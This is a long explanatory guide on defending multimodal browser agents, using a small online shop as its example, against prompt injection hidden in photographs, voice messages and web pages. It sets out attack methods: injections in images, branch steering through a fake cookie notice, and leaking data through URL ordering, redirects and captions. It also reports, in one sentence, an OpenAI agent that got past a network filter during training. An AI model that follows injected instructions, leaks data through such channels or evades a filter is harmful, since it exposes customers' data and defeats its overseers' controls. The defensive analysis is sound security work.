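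Only malicious items count as attempts. If one dishonest supplier provided 20 of the shop's 200 photographs and put an injection in each, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 18%, assuming independent attempts with a 1% success rate. Applying the formula to all 200 photographs and 20 voice messages would give 89%, which is far too high if the rest are harmless. However, one malicious photograph may count as several attempts if it stays on the screen while the agent takes several steps.

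An attacker can also spread attempts across many victims. If 1% of attempts succeed, sending one malicious photograph to each of 10,000 similar shops would hijack about 100 agents, even though each owner faces only a small risk.

### Why academic studies report much higher rates

Adaptive attacks in AdaptiveVPI compromised agents about 92% of the time, and WebMirage's altered images succeeded at almost the same rate. Both studies used open models that were mostly older or much smaller than Opus 5 and Astra and probably had less training against injections. MIRAGE, another altered-image attack, succeeded in only 8.4% of tasks against the closed model GPT-5.4.

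The attacks also differ. WebMirage's attacker has the model's weights, and AdaptiveVPI's pop-ups hide their malicious purpose behind routine wording. OpenAI says its Gray Swan test uses instructions embedded in untrusted content. Those attacks come from competitions held in early 2026, before Astra's release, so their creators probably had no chance to revise them against it, whereas AdaptiveVPI's attacker could revise each page after a failure.

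Some of the gap comes from what each study counts. GPT-Red's 0.21% is an average over all queries, including those with weak attacks. AdaptiveVPI measures how often a malicious page succeeds after the attacker has searched for an effective version, and it counts typing anything into a fake login page as a compromise. WebMirage's 91.9% covers only tasks the agent had completed when no attack was present. TechRepublic cautions that OpenAI's percentages measure successful attempts in its test environments, not the probability of a breach in normal use.

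An attacker who can make many attempts with images could still succeed against recent commercial models. In *Repeat-After-Me*, images with added text made Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 call the attacker's chosen tool in 47% of cases, after up to 1,600 queries per case. The Gray Swan results for Opus 5 and Astra cover at most 15 attempts. *Repeat-After-Me* did not test those two models, which may resist better.

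Finished products have also failed when an attacker used an unfamiliar approach. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that LayerX's puzzle got past the guardrails of Atlas and Comet. LayerX tested versions that predate Opus 5 and Astra, so its result doesn't contradict the newer figures.

### Whether training can eliminate the problem

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it with scams and social engineering. The company expects attackers to keep adapting and aims to make successful attacks rarer and more expensive. When Anthropic reported the 1.4% rate for Opus 4.5, it likewise wrote that a rate of about 1% is still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent is immune.

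The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that prompt injection may never be fully eliminated. Adversarial training makes a model less likely to treat data as instructions, but the model still processes both in one sequence.

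## Separating media analysis from browser control

Developers can also prepare for an attacker hijacking the model by dividing the agent in two. A quarantined model processes the photographs and recordings but has no tools or logins. A separate component acts on websites but never receives the media or any free text the quarantined model derives from it. An instruction hidden in a photograph therefore reaches only the quarantined model, which has no tools to carry it out.

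### From two models to tracked data

Willison (2023) proposed this division in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model handles anything a stranger might have written. Ordinary software, which he calls the controller, passes work between them.

Suppose the user wants a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email. The controller stores the email as VAR1 and returns only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2 and displays it to the user when the privileged model sends the command. The privileged model receives only the names VAR1 and VAR2, not the email or the summary. Willison allows one exception, which is that the controller can pass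 the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model after checking that it is on a fixed list of options.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and fails if a single mistake passes raw text to the privileged model. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness, which Willison (2025) explains using their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in a file of meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so a malicious instruction in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker, even though it has followed its plan exactly.

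DeepMind's system, CaMeL, addresses this by tracking data. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before any untrusted data arrives. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the tags record where each value came from and who may read it. An address extracted from the notes inherits the notes' tags. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or denies the call. An email policy might allow only known recipients, so the assistant would have to ask the user before sending anything to the attacker's address.

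These policies provide much of the protection. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents a similar system, FIDES, which stopped every injection in its benchmark when policy checks were on but allowed practical attacks when they were off. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that users may tire of approval requests.

Tags can also miss information revealed by a program's choices. Suppose a program labels a product "popular" only if a particular customer has ordered it. The label contains no customer data, but it reveals the order. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) finds that tags that track data but ignore such choices are not enough for some plans. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows that CaMeL can miss this kind of leak when the program skips a branch.

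### Captioning the photographs

The shop's captioning job is the same for every picture, so a developer can write the whole program in advance:

1. Ordinary code collects the 200 files and the product number that belongs to each.
2. For each file, the code makes a new call to the quarantined model and asks for a caption of at most 120 characters and a category from a list of 12.
3. The code checks the reply. It sets aside any caption that is too long or contains a web address or a long run of digits, and any category that isn't on the list.
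4. A separate publishing process, whose login can change only captions and categories, saves the caption as plain text under that product number.

Under the rules in *SPA* (2026), a quarantined model has no tools and no memory of the overall plan, and it must return one reply in a set format. The format should include a failure value, so the model can return that value for an unreadable photograph instead of inventing a caption.

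A supplier who hijacks the quarantined model controls the caption and category of that one photograph. The caption could describe a polyester jacket as leather, or state that a cake contains no nuts when it does. Computed changes to the pixels can cause the same errors without written instructions. The length limit offers little protection, since "Contains no nuts" takes only 16 characters. The owner would still need to check safety claims against the shop's product records.

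The hijacked model can't open the order page or add a staff member to the admin site. It also can't publish a customer's phone number in a caption, because its input contains one photograph and no customer data. This protection depends on making a new call for each file, because if one call handled all 200 photographs, one malicious picture could change the other 199 captions. The code also supplies the product number, so the model can't attach its caption to a competitor's product.

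A stranger may still have influenced the published caption. If the owner later asks an ordinary browser agent to tidy up the product pages, an instruction in a caption reaches a model that has tools. Putting the text in a structured format doesn't prevent this, because a field labelled "caption" can contain a command as easily as a description. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) found that 63.7% of injections leaked into the summaries its reading agent wrote, even though the summaries were in JSON, a structured data format.

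### Typed fields instead of transcripts

Transcripts are longer than captions and harder to restrict. Giving the acting model transcripts, or text copied from images, would undo the separation and deliver any injection as text, the form models follow most readily. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang et al.) found that vision models were 2 to 300 times less likely to follow an instruction shown in an image than the same instruction in text.

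The program can often work with a few typed fields and keep the transcript for the owner to read. A possible set for the shop's voice messages is:

| Field | Permitted values | What code can check | Error that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of message | Order, change, complaint, question, other | The value is on the list | A complaint recorded as a question |
| Order number | Eight digits | The order exists and belongs to this customer | Another order by the same customer |
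| Quantity | 1 to 20 | The number is in range | 12 lamps instead of 2 |
| Delivery date | A date in the next 60 days | The date is in range | The wrong day |
| Transcript | Up to 500 characters | Length and permitted characters | Any false or malicious wording |

A field with *N* permitted values can carry at most log₂ *N* bits of information. A field that selects one of the five message types can therefore carry about 2.3 bits. A 500-character transcript drawn from 64 possible characters can carry 500 × 6 = 3,000 bits, enough for detailed instructions.

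Even a one-bit answer from the model can cause harm if the program uses it to trigger an important action. *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) describes how a false claim about an image can trigger a tool call without the model following any injected command. If the shop automatically refunded customers whenever the model reported broken goods in a photograph, an attacker could get a refund just by making the model answer "broken". The owner should confirm such refunds, preferably after looking at the photograph.

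A quarantined model can also draft replies, provided the code gives it only one customer's message and order. If the model is hijacked, its draft might promise a refund, but it couldn't include another customer's address. The code should select the order using the account that sent the message. If the model chose the order based on what the speaker said, the speaker could name another customer's order.

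Willison notes that a quarantined model can be smaller than the planning model and may run on the user's own computer. The shop's photographs and voice messages could then stay on the premises, and the planning model's provider would receive only the owner's request.

### Why browser control is harder

A program can call a "save caption" function without examining a page, but an agent that clicks a Save button first has to find it on a page that may contain a supplier's photograph or a customer's note. In *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) point out that the effect of a click depends on the page. Clicking the same spot might open a product on one page and place an order or delete something on another. A policy can sensibly restrict "send email" by recipient, but restricting clicks requires knowing what is under the pointer.

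*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the CaMeL design to agents that operate a screen. A planning model writes a complete program before anything appears on the screen, with branches for expected situations. When the program runs, a quarantined vision model describes the screen or supplies the coordinates of a named button. The program then checks a predicted condition, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. The planning model never receives the description, the coordinates or the result of the check.

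The planner's programs are long because they have to cover many possibilities in advance. They averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo, a benchmark where agents call named functions. About half the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used.

The isolation also reduces the number of tasks completed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, as an ordinary agent limited to 15 steps, completed 109 of the automatically scored tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop and browser work. With planning separated from the screen, the system completed 31 of those 109 in a single attempt and 62 in at least one of five attempts. The paper's headline claim that the design retains up to 57% of performance is based on the five attempts, while a single attempt retained 28%. Extra attempts help only if someone can recognise the successful one, and in a live online shop a failed attempt may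 already have changed a product page.

Stronger planning models may reduce this loss. Foerster and colleagues tried three screen-operating models on the same 60 tasks, and their five-attempt results were within 3.3 percentage points of each other, but changing the planner made a much larger difference. The full design used about 1.9 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

### Steering a fixed plan

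An attacker can influence which branch of a finished program runs but can't add steps to it. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Cookie notices are so common that the planner usually includes a step for closing them. In one attack, the researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advert. The program called the vision model to find a cookie notice, the model returned the advert's coordinates, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site.

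The team tested two checks against this attack. One compared the screenshot with the page's code. It stopped the attack when the advertising system's own code marked the banner as an advert, but failed on a type of banner whose code the attacker could rewrite to resemble a cookie notice. The other used an independent model to confirm the result. It had difficulty blocking clicks on fake cookie notices without also blocking legitimate clicks. An advert with computed pixel changes got past it even at a setting strict enough to cause many false alarms.

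A hijacked vision model can also return false coordinates. If the shop's program is meant to click Save and the model returns the position of Delete, the agent deletes the product even though nobody wrote a deletion step. Piet and colleagues warn that fixing a program in advance doesn't guarantee what each click will do. The attacker still has fewer options than against an ordinary agent, because the program clicks only at planned steps and no model can start a new task partway through.

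### Hiding strangers' content from the agent

An agent can still choose its steps from the live page if other software first removes the parts that outsiders control. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) replaces reviews, adverts and images from outsiders with labelled placeholders. The agent can ask a quarantined model about a placeholder, but the answer must be true or false, a number, a date or a choice from a list. The user must approve any free-text answer.

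On ten purpose-built websites, agents with this protection completed about as many tasks as agents without it, and the typical cost per task rose by 5% to 84%. Someone has to label the untrusted areas of each site. A model given only the page's structure could do much of the labelling, but it missed 5.8% of the untrusted element groups on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab. Any attacker content in a missed group would remain visible to the agent.

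Restricted answers can still mislead the agent. When the agent has to choose among several items and the quarantined model wrongly answers "true" for the attacker's, the agent acts on the wrong item. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by tracking what the agent has learned. Website operators label each page element to show whether they vouch for it and which sites may receive it. The software around the agent hides private data and strangers' content until the agent asks to see it. Once the agent has revealed a stranger's content, it needs the user's approval for each later click on a site where the user might have an account, and for sending private data to a site that the data's label doesn't permit.

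Zverev and colleagues compared both systems using five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They assumed that an attacker fully controls any model that receives a stranger's content. Between 4.6% and 6.8% of attacks succeeded against masking with restricted answers, and none succeeded against SPIDES. SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of ordinary tasks and needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. The researchers assumed that the user always recognises a harmful request, and the guarantee also depends on correct labels.

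Neither system suits the shop's captions well, because a caption is free text derived from a stranger's picture. Under SPIDES, the agent would have to reveal each caption before entering it, so the owner would apparently have to approve saving all 200. Zverev and colleagues also tested agents that read pages as text rather than screenshots, and they left out file uploads.

### Files and programming interfaces

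The owner can avoid most of these difficulties by captioning the photographs without a browser agent. If the shop software has a programming interface, the captioning program can fetch photographs and save captions through named functions. If it doesn't, the owner could download the photographs, run the program on the folder, check the resulting spreadsheet and import it into the admin site, without giving any model the login.

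A programming interface doesn't protect an agent that still reads untrusted content before choosing each call. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, compared such an agent with Baya, their system that writes its program before any live content arrives:

| System | Tasks completed (%) | Attack success (%) | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
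| Ordinary agent, browser only | 55.1 | 25.5 | 60 |
| Ordinary agent, browser and programming interface | 66.7 | 16.2 | 87 |
| Baya | 77.8 | 0 | 327 |

Baya was slower but completed more tasks, partly because its interface documented each site's rules. Chow and colleagues built that interface by hand for every site and filled gaps with fixed browser scripts. The native interface of one test site, a forum, covered only a third of its tasks. The zero also excludes false results, which Chow and colleagues put outside their scope, such as when a hijacked quarantined model chooses the wrong product.

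When a program fails, Baya's planning model receives the error message and can rewrite the program up to three times. A message that quoted website content would give an attacker a way to reach the planner, so Baya allows only error messages that contain no website content. In the shop, suppliers name their own image files, so the program should report that file 37 failed without repeating its name.

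### Media tasks that fit separation

Separation suits tasks where the owner can decide beforehand what will happen to the result. These include captioning, sorting photographs into categories, flagging blurred pictures, extracting order numbers and transcribing messages for a person to read. Piet and colleagues judged that 81% of 860 tasks in the WebArena benchmark needed no model while the program ran, and the other 19% needed only quarantined ones. They assumed complete programming interfaces, which many sites lack. Most media work would fall into the 19%, because ordinary code can't do tasks such as captioning a photograph.

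A quarantined model can also choose among pictures, though with more risk. It could select the best of ten supplier photographs for the home page, and if hijacked, it would at worst select the attacker's. If the choice triggered a purchase, the owner would want to review it before the purchase went through.

Separation fails when the recording or picture determines what the agent should do next. To carry out whatever a customer asks for in a recording, or to follow a repair video step by step on an unfamiliar site, the agent must let the media influence its plan. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes designs that plan everything first as less suitable for long tasks that need repeated feedback. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) likewise recommends full advance plans for uniform, highly structured sites and step-by-step planning for sites that change or reveal only part of what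 the agent needs.

The owner can sometimes narrow an open-ended task until it fits. The shop could define a few requests to handle automatically, such as resending an invoice to the address already on file, instead of telling an agent to do whatever customers ask. A quarantined model would label each of the 20 messages as one of these requests or "other", and the owner would handle the "other" messages personally. Foerster, Nikolić, Zverev, Chow and their colleagues tested their designs on screens, web pages and programming interfaces, so it is still unknown how often a model would sort real voice messages correctly, with or without an attacker.

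## Limiting accounts, sites, network access and actions

Even a well-separated design needs a process to log in to the admin site and save the captions. If an attacker takes control of that process, or of an ordinary browser agent, the damage depends on which accounts, sites and files it can reach. The owner can set most limits on this access before the job starts, and they apply whether the attacker's instruction came from a photograph, a recording or a pop-up.

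Trail of Bits divides an agentic browser into four trust zones: the chat context, where the agent keeps its history; outside companies' servers, mainly the model provider's; the websites the user visits; and the rest of the internet. Separate profiles and accounts with limited access reduce the private data that moves from websites into the chat context. Site lists and network filters restrict where that data can go next. None of these measures control data once it reaches the provider's servers.

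Meta's "Rule of Two" can help the owner choose limits for each task. Under the rule, an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with outsiders. The captioning job needs strangers' photographs and the ability to change product pages, so the owner should remove access to customer data. Drafting replies needs strangers' recordings and customer data, so the owner should remove the ability to send. An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. For example, one with no access to customer data could publish 200 false captions.

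### A browser profile without personal logins

A browser profile keeps its own cookies, saved passwords and history. If the owner creates a new profile and signs in only to the admin site, a hijacked agent using that profile can't open the owner's bank account or private email. This also blocks the account takeovers that Zenity demonstrated, in which the agent read login codes in Gmail. Setup takes a few minutes, and the owner has to sign in again. The new profile doesn't protect the admin site itself, because the agent is logged in there.

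Gemini in Chrome, Claude in Chrome and OpenAI's Chrome extension work with the accounts in the user's Chrome profile. OpenAI recommends its extension for tasks that need those logins and the app's own browser for public pages (*Codex Chrome extension*). Anthropic recommends a separate Chrome profile without access to sensitive accounts.

Other products start without the user's logins. Brave creates a new profile for AI browsing and keeps its cookies and site data separate from those of the regular profile. Brave made the feature available for early testing in all its release channels in May 2026, but users still have to turn on an experimental setting to use it. ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote computer and has no access to the user's own tabs, cookies or saved passwords, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*.

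Atlas, now discontinued, had a logged-out mode in which the agent used no existing cookies (OpenAI, *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*). A cloud browser user can get a similar effect by clearing old cookies and not signing in.

An isolated browser loses much of its security value if the user copies logins into it from their usual browser. The browser built into Claude's desktop app can import cookies this way. When the feature launched in August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* promised that the import would leave out banking, email and single sign-on sites unless the user included them. Anthropic's support page, *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, now describes a list in which every site is selected by default, with those sensitive sites labelled and listed first. A user who accepts the list without reading it would give the agent access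 to their email and possibly their bank account.

### Accounts that can do only one job

A captioning agent doesn't need to export orders, issue refunds or add staff, but the owner's login can probably do all three. If the shop software allows it, the owner can create a staff account that can only edit product text. The admin site's server will then refuse to open the order page, even if an injected instruction leads the agent to request it.

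A narrow account also keeps private data out of screenshots. If the agent's account can't access orders, the admin site shouldn't show it the panel of recent orders beside the product editor, so the customers' names in that panel don't reach the model or its provider. The site's change log can also list the agent's edits separately from the owner's, which makes a batch of bad edits easier to find and undo.

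The agent can still misuse any permission its account has. Shop software often puts captions, prices and product deletion under a single permission, so an account meant for captions might also be able to reduce every price to a penny. Before the agent starts, the owner should sign in with the new account and check whether it can open orders, change a price or delete a test product. If the software has only one kind of account, the owner can't restrict the agent this way and has much less reason to let it log in.

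Company access rules don't necessarily limit what a browser agent can reach. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) explains that agents in Chrome Enterprise can't open or export data that the employee isn't authorised to use. This rule doesn't restrict an agent working for a shop owner who is authorised to use everything.

### Lists of permitted sites

A list of allowed sites stops the agent from opening an attacker's website or an unrelated account. For the captioning job, the list could contain only the admin site. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes how administrators can block every site by default and then add exceptions by protocol, host and port. Employees can't approve a blocked site themselves. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a less strict control for individuals, in which Claude proposes a plan that names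 the sites it will use and needs approval to use any others.

Chrome tries to make the list of allowed sites automatically for each task. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two sets of origins, one that the agent may only read from and one that it may both read from and act on. If a supplier's site were in the first set and the admin site in the second, the agent could read a product specification but couldn't type a customer's address into the supplier's contact form. A separate gating function approves additions to the sets. It receives no untrusted web content, so an injected instruction can't reach it directly.

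The first release tracked only the sites where the agent could act. That may explain why, about two months later, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Gemini could still read frames from other sites. In August 2026, Berschadski still described limiting the agent to origins relevant to the task, but didn't say whether Chrome had added the separate read-only set.

The main drawback of site lists is that they interrupt the user. A job may stop because the admin site uses a domain that isn't on the list for sign-in or image storage, and research across unfamiliar websites becomes tedious. The shop's captioning job is interrupted less than most because it needs few sites.

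A list also doesn't block a stranger's content on a permitted site, such as a supplier's photograph in the admin site. Some lists restrict the agent but not the browser's network traffic. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls* explains that its lists control which addresses Claude can navigate to and act on. If a person types a blocked address into Claude's built-in browser, the page still loads, but Claude's tools are disabled. A picture embedded in a permitted page could presumably still load from an unlisted server, with data carried in the picture's address.

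### Network filters and data in addresses

An egress filter covers that traffic too, if all the browser's requests pass through it. For the shop, it might permit the admin site, the model provider and a few servers that supply the admin site's scripts and pictures. It would then block visits and hidden image requests to the attacker's own server.

A filter in the office router can usually check only the site's name, because encryption hides the path and contents of a request from equipment between the browser and the website. A filter inside the browser can check the whole address and the data being sent. Either kind also has to control domain name lookups, which can carry data out too.

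Permitted sites can still carry data to an attacker in several ways:

- **Redirects:** an address on a permitted site may forward the browser elsewhere. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives this as a reason not to rely on lists of trusted sites. A filter that checks every request, including the redirected one, can catch it.
- **Shared services:** the owner and the attacker may both have accounts with the same file-storage or analytics company. The filter sees a permitted name whichever account receives the data.
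- **Publishing:** the agent can put private data in a caption on the shop's own site, where the attacker can read it.

OpenAI therefore also checks complete addresses. Its crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, builds an index of public pages. Before the agent fetches an address automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the index. An article's ordinary address will probably be there, but the same address with a customer's email added almost certainly won't. If the address is missing, the software has the agent try another site or warns the user. Chrome similarly restricts addresses written by the model to known public ones.

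An attacker can still send small amounts of data through addresses that pass this check. If ten public pages stand for the digits 0 to 9, the order in which an agent visits them can encode a phone number. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests preventing repeat visits to the same address, or caching the response so that the server doesn't receive a second request. Ten pages that the agent can visit only once each allow about 3.6 million complete orderings, far fewer than the 100 billion possible 11-digit numbers. The attacker could get around this by publishing 110 pages, one for each digit in each position, but would need to get them all into the index and make the agent open 11 of them. This is fast enough to steal a login code, though slow for a customer list.

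When OpenAI's Safe Url safeguard detects that information from the conversation would go to a third party, it shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer, according to *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*. OpenAI claims only that Safe Url protects against data leaking quietly through the address itself. The check doesn't make a page's contents trustworthy. OpenAI named Atlas and Deep Research among the products that used it. The documentation for the replacement cloud browser doesn't mention Safe Url, so users can't assume that this browser works the same way.

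Lockdown Mode goes further by restricting browsing to cached pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). It also turns off Agent Mode, live connectors and file downloads. Someone asking questions about a confidential document may accept those losses, but the shop's agent couldn't save any captions. OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

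In September 2026, an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training, so it makes sense to test a filter before relying on it. The owner, or whoever looks after the shop's computers, could try to send a made-up customer's name to a harmless test server through a page address, an embedded image, a form, a redirect and a domain name lookup. The test should use the same profile and software as the agent, because a filter may cover one browser but not another.

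### Local files, the microphone and saved passwords

An agent that captions a shop's photographs needs no other files. The owner can copy the photographs into an empty folder and give the agent access only to that folder. A hijacked agent could still send out the photographs, but not the shop's tax records or order exports. Copying the files for each batch is a small chore.

OpenAI's Chrome extension can't upload local files until the user turns on access to file addresses in Chrome's settings. Workspace administrators can also control uploads and downloads for each site. These settings cover browser use, but an agent that controls the whole desktop may be able to open files through other programs. Anthropic warns that Claude's computer-use feature lacks the permission checks that apply to Claude's other tools in Cowork.

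The microphone can stay off because the customers' voice messages are already files. Turning it off stops someone in the shop, or a video playing nearby, from giving the agent commands, but the owner can no longer speak to the agent either. Turning it off doesn't protect against commands inside the recordings.

Passwords are harder to remove from the task, but the model doesn't have to process them. Chrome asks for confirmation before signing in through Google's password manager and doesn't give the model direct access to stored passwords. The cloud browser has a sign-in form that sends the username and password to the remote browser without showing them to the model. A separate model first checks the request for signs of phishing, and the user can inspect the website's address and a preview of the form. With 1Password's integration for Claude, the password manager fills in the login.

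A hijacked agent can't reveal a password its model never received, and sites that ask for the password again before changing account settings have some extra protection. But after sign-in, the agent can use the open session to read orders or change products without knowing the password. The exposure is far worse if the password manager is unlocked in the agent's browser, as Zenity showed by stealing a 1Password vault through Comet. The agent's profile should therefore contain only the shop login, or no saved passwords.

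### Shorter sessions

Suppose the captioning job takes two hours and the admin site's login lasts 30 days. The agent's browser would stay signed in for almost 30 days afterward. During a later task on an unrelated website, an injection could redirect the agent to use that session.

Logins in ChatGPT's cloud browser and Claude's built-in browser carry over to later tasks. OpenAI lets users clear the data for one site or all sites. Signing out of the admin site first is better, because many sites then cancel the session on their server. Clearing cookies only removes the browser's copy, and a copy the attacker has already taken might still work.

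With short sessions, the owner will have to enter a password and probably a security code for every batch, and a long job may stop halfway when the session expires. Short sessions also don't reduce what an attacker can do while the job is running, and stealing 1,000 customer records could take minutes.

Permissions can also outlast a job. OpenAI's enterprise settings let an ordinary website approval last for one turn (the work done in response to one message) or a whole conversation. Saved "always allow" approvals are separate, and administrators can forbid them. The shop only needs approvals that last for one job.

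### What a confirmation can catch

A confirmation lets a person stop an action that the account and site list permit. Chrome requires one before the agent opens any banking or medical site on a fixed list. For purchases, payments and messages, Parker says only that the agent will "try to pause". A classifier can misjudge whether an action on an unfamiliar page is consequential.

Anthropic offers three approval modes. In the first, Claude stops for the user to approve either individual actions or a plan it may then carry out. In the second, the default for the side panel in Cowork, an automatic check reviews each action and prompts the user only when it finds a problem. The third has neither approvals nor automatic checks. Anthropic also lists things Claude must never do, including making purchases, permanently deleting files and completing instructions found in web content. A simple software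 rule can't enforce the last prohibition, because the model has to recognise that an instruction came from someone other than the user, and an injection succeeds when the model fails to do so.

If the agent needed five actions for each of the 200 photographs and the owner spent 10 seconds checking each action, the approvals would take nearly three hours, and few people would keep reading carefully. Brave argues that frequent prompts with little context train users to ignore warnings, so it doesn't ask for permission site by site. OpenAI makes a similar argument against overly strict site lists, although by default its browsers ask before using a new website. Neither company gives figures for how often tired users approve something harmful.

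Brave's objection is less relevant to the shop. The captioning job needs one site, so the owner should see almost no requests for site access, and one for an unfamiliar address would stand out. Reviewing all 200 captions once before publication is more practical than answering 1,000 separate prompts, and would take about 33 minutes at 10 seconds a caption.

Even an attentive owner can approve a theft if the approval prompt doesn't show what will happen. A prompt that names only a website, or only a software library as in Zenity's attack on Claude, doesn't show what data will be sent. The model requesting the action also shouldn't write the prompt, because a hijacked model could describe a transfer of customer records as "saving progress". Ordinary software should fill in the final address after any redirects, the recipient, the exact text and the names of any files. For a draft reply, the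 owner needs to read the whole message.

A confirmation attached to a purchase button doesn't cover an order placed through the site's own assistant, as in Zenity's attack on Atlas. OpenAI's desktop browser also supports site tools, which are actions a website offers directly to ChatGPT, such as updating a shopping cart. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* warns that these tools may expose functions that don't appear on the page and carry risks of data theft and prompt injection.

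If the shop's admin software includes an assistant that can edit orders or issue refunds, the owner should check whether the limits on the agent's staff account also apply to the assistant. If they don't, restricting the account offers little protection. A second factor that the admin site requires before any refund would still work, because it applies however the refund is requested.

Some products add another model to check actions between confirmations. Chrome's User Alignment Critic receives the user's goal and information about the proposed action, but no raw web content, and it can reject the action. Brave's checker receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the agent's reply. An attacker can't send a message directly to either checker, but Brave acknowledges that page content could make the agent write a reply designed to fool its checker. In principle, both checkers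 also have trouble catching harmful actions that fit the task. The owner asked the agent to save a caption, so a checker would have to compare the caption's wording with the photograph and shop records to discover that it is false.

### Whether to avoid AI browsers altogether

In December 2025, the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers for the time being. When Atlas launched, Willison found the risks insurmountably high and thought the main defence was to expect users to watch the agent constantly. Anthropic strongly advises against using its own browser agent with work accounts that contain sensitive company data, or on sites that contain other people's personal information. Both warnings apply to an admin site full of customer orders.

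Banning browser agents is simple and prevents every attack that depends on one, including attacks nobody has discovered yet. Testing a filter or model can't guarantee protection against those. A company that handles medical or financial records has good reason to accept the lost convenience, particularly if it can't restrict what employees' accounts can do.

If the shop's admin site can import finished captions, using a browser agent to enter them adds risk for very little gain. If it can't, an agent could save the hour and 40 minutes it would take to enter 200 captions by hand at 30 seconds each. That use is reasonable if the agent's account is limited to product text, since the attacker could not reach customer data through it. Giving the agent the owner's full login would expose every customer's records, which isn't worth the time saved.

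### Permissions for the shop

The permissions below are for a shop whose software supports restricted accounts and whose owner uses a new browser profile with an egress filter. A quarantined model captions each photograph separately, and transcription software runs on the owner's computer.

| Task | Account | Sites | Files | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write 200 captions | None | Model provider only | One photograph per request | Owner reviews all captions before publication |
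| Enter the approved captions | Staff account for product text | Admin site, its necessary servers and the model provider | The approved list | Software compares saved captions with the list |
| Transcribe 20 voice messages | None | None | The 20 recordings | Owner reads the transcripts |
| Draft 20 replies | None | Model provider only | One transcript and that customer's order per request | Owner reads and sends each reply |
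| Issue refunds, export orders, change staff or delete products | Owner's account, with no agent access | Admin site | Only what the owner chooses | Owner does the work personally |

No single process has both a stranger's recording and a login. However, the agent that enters the captions has a login, and supplier photographs may appear on the pages where it works. A photograph that hijacks the agent could make it save the wrong text, change other product fields or, if the staff account permits it, delete a product. The comparison with the approved list would catch altered captions but not a changed price, so the software should also compare the other product fields with a copy made before the job.

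Replies can still expose customer data, and the model provider receives each transcript and order. A hijacked drafting model can also write a reply containing a refund promise or false advice, which a hurried owner may send.

A false caption, such as the one about nuts in a cake, may pass every check in the table. The owner may approve it after a 10-second glance, and the agent will then save exactly the approved text.
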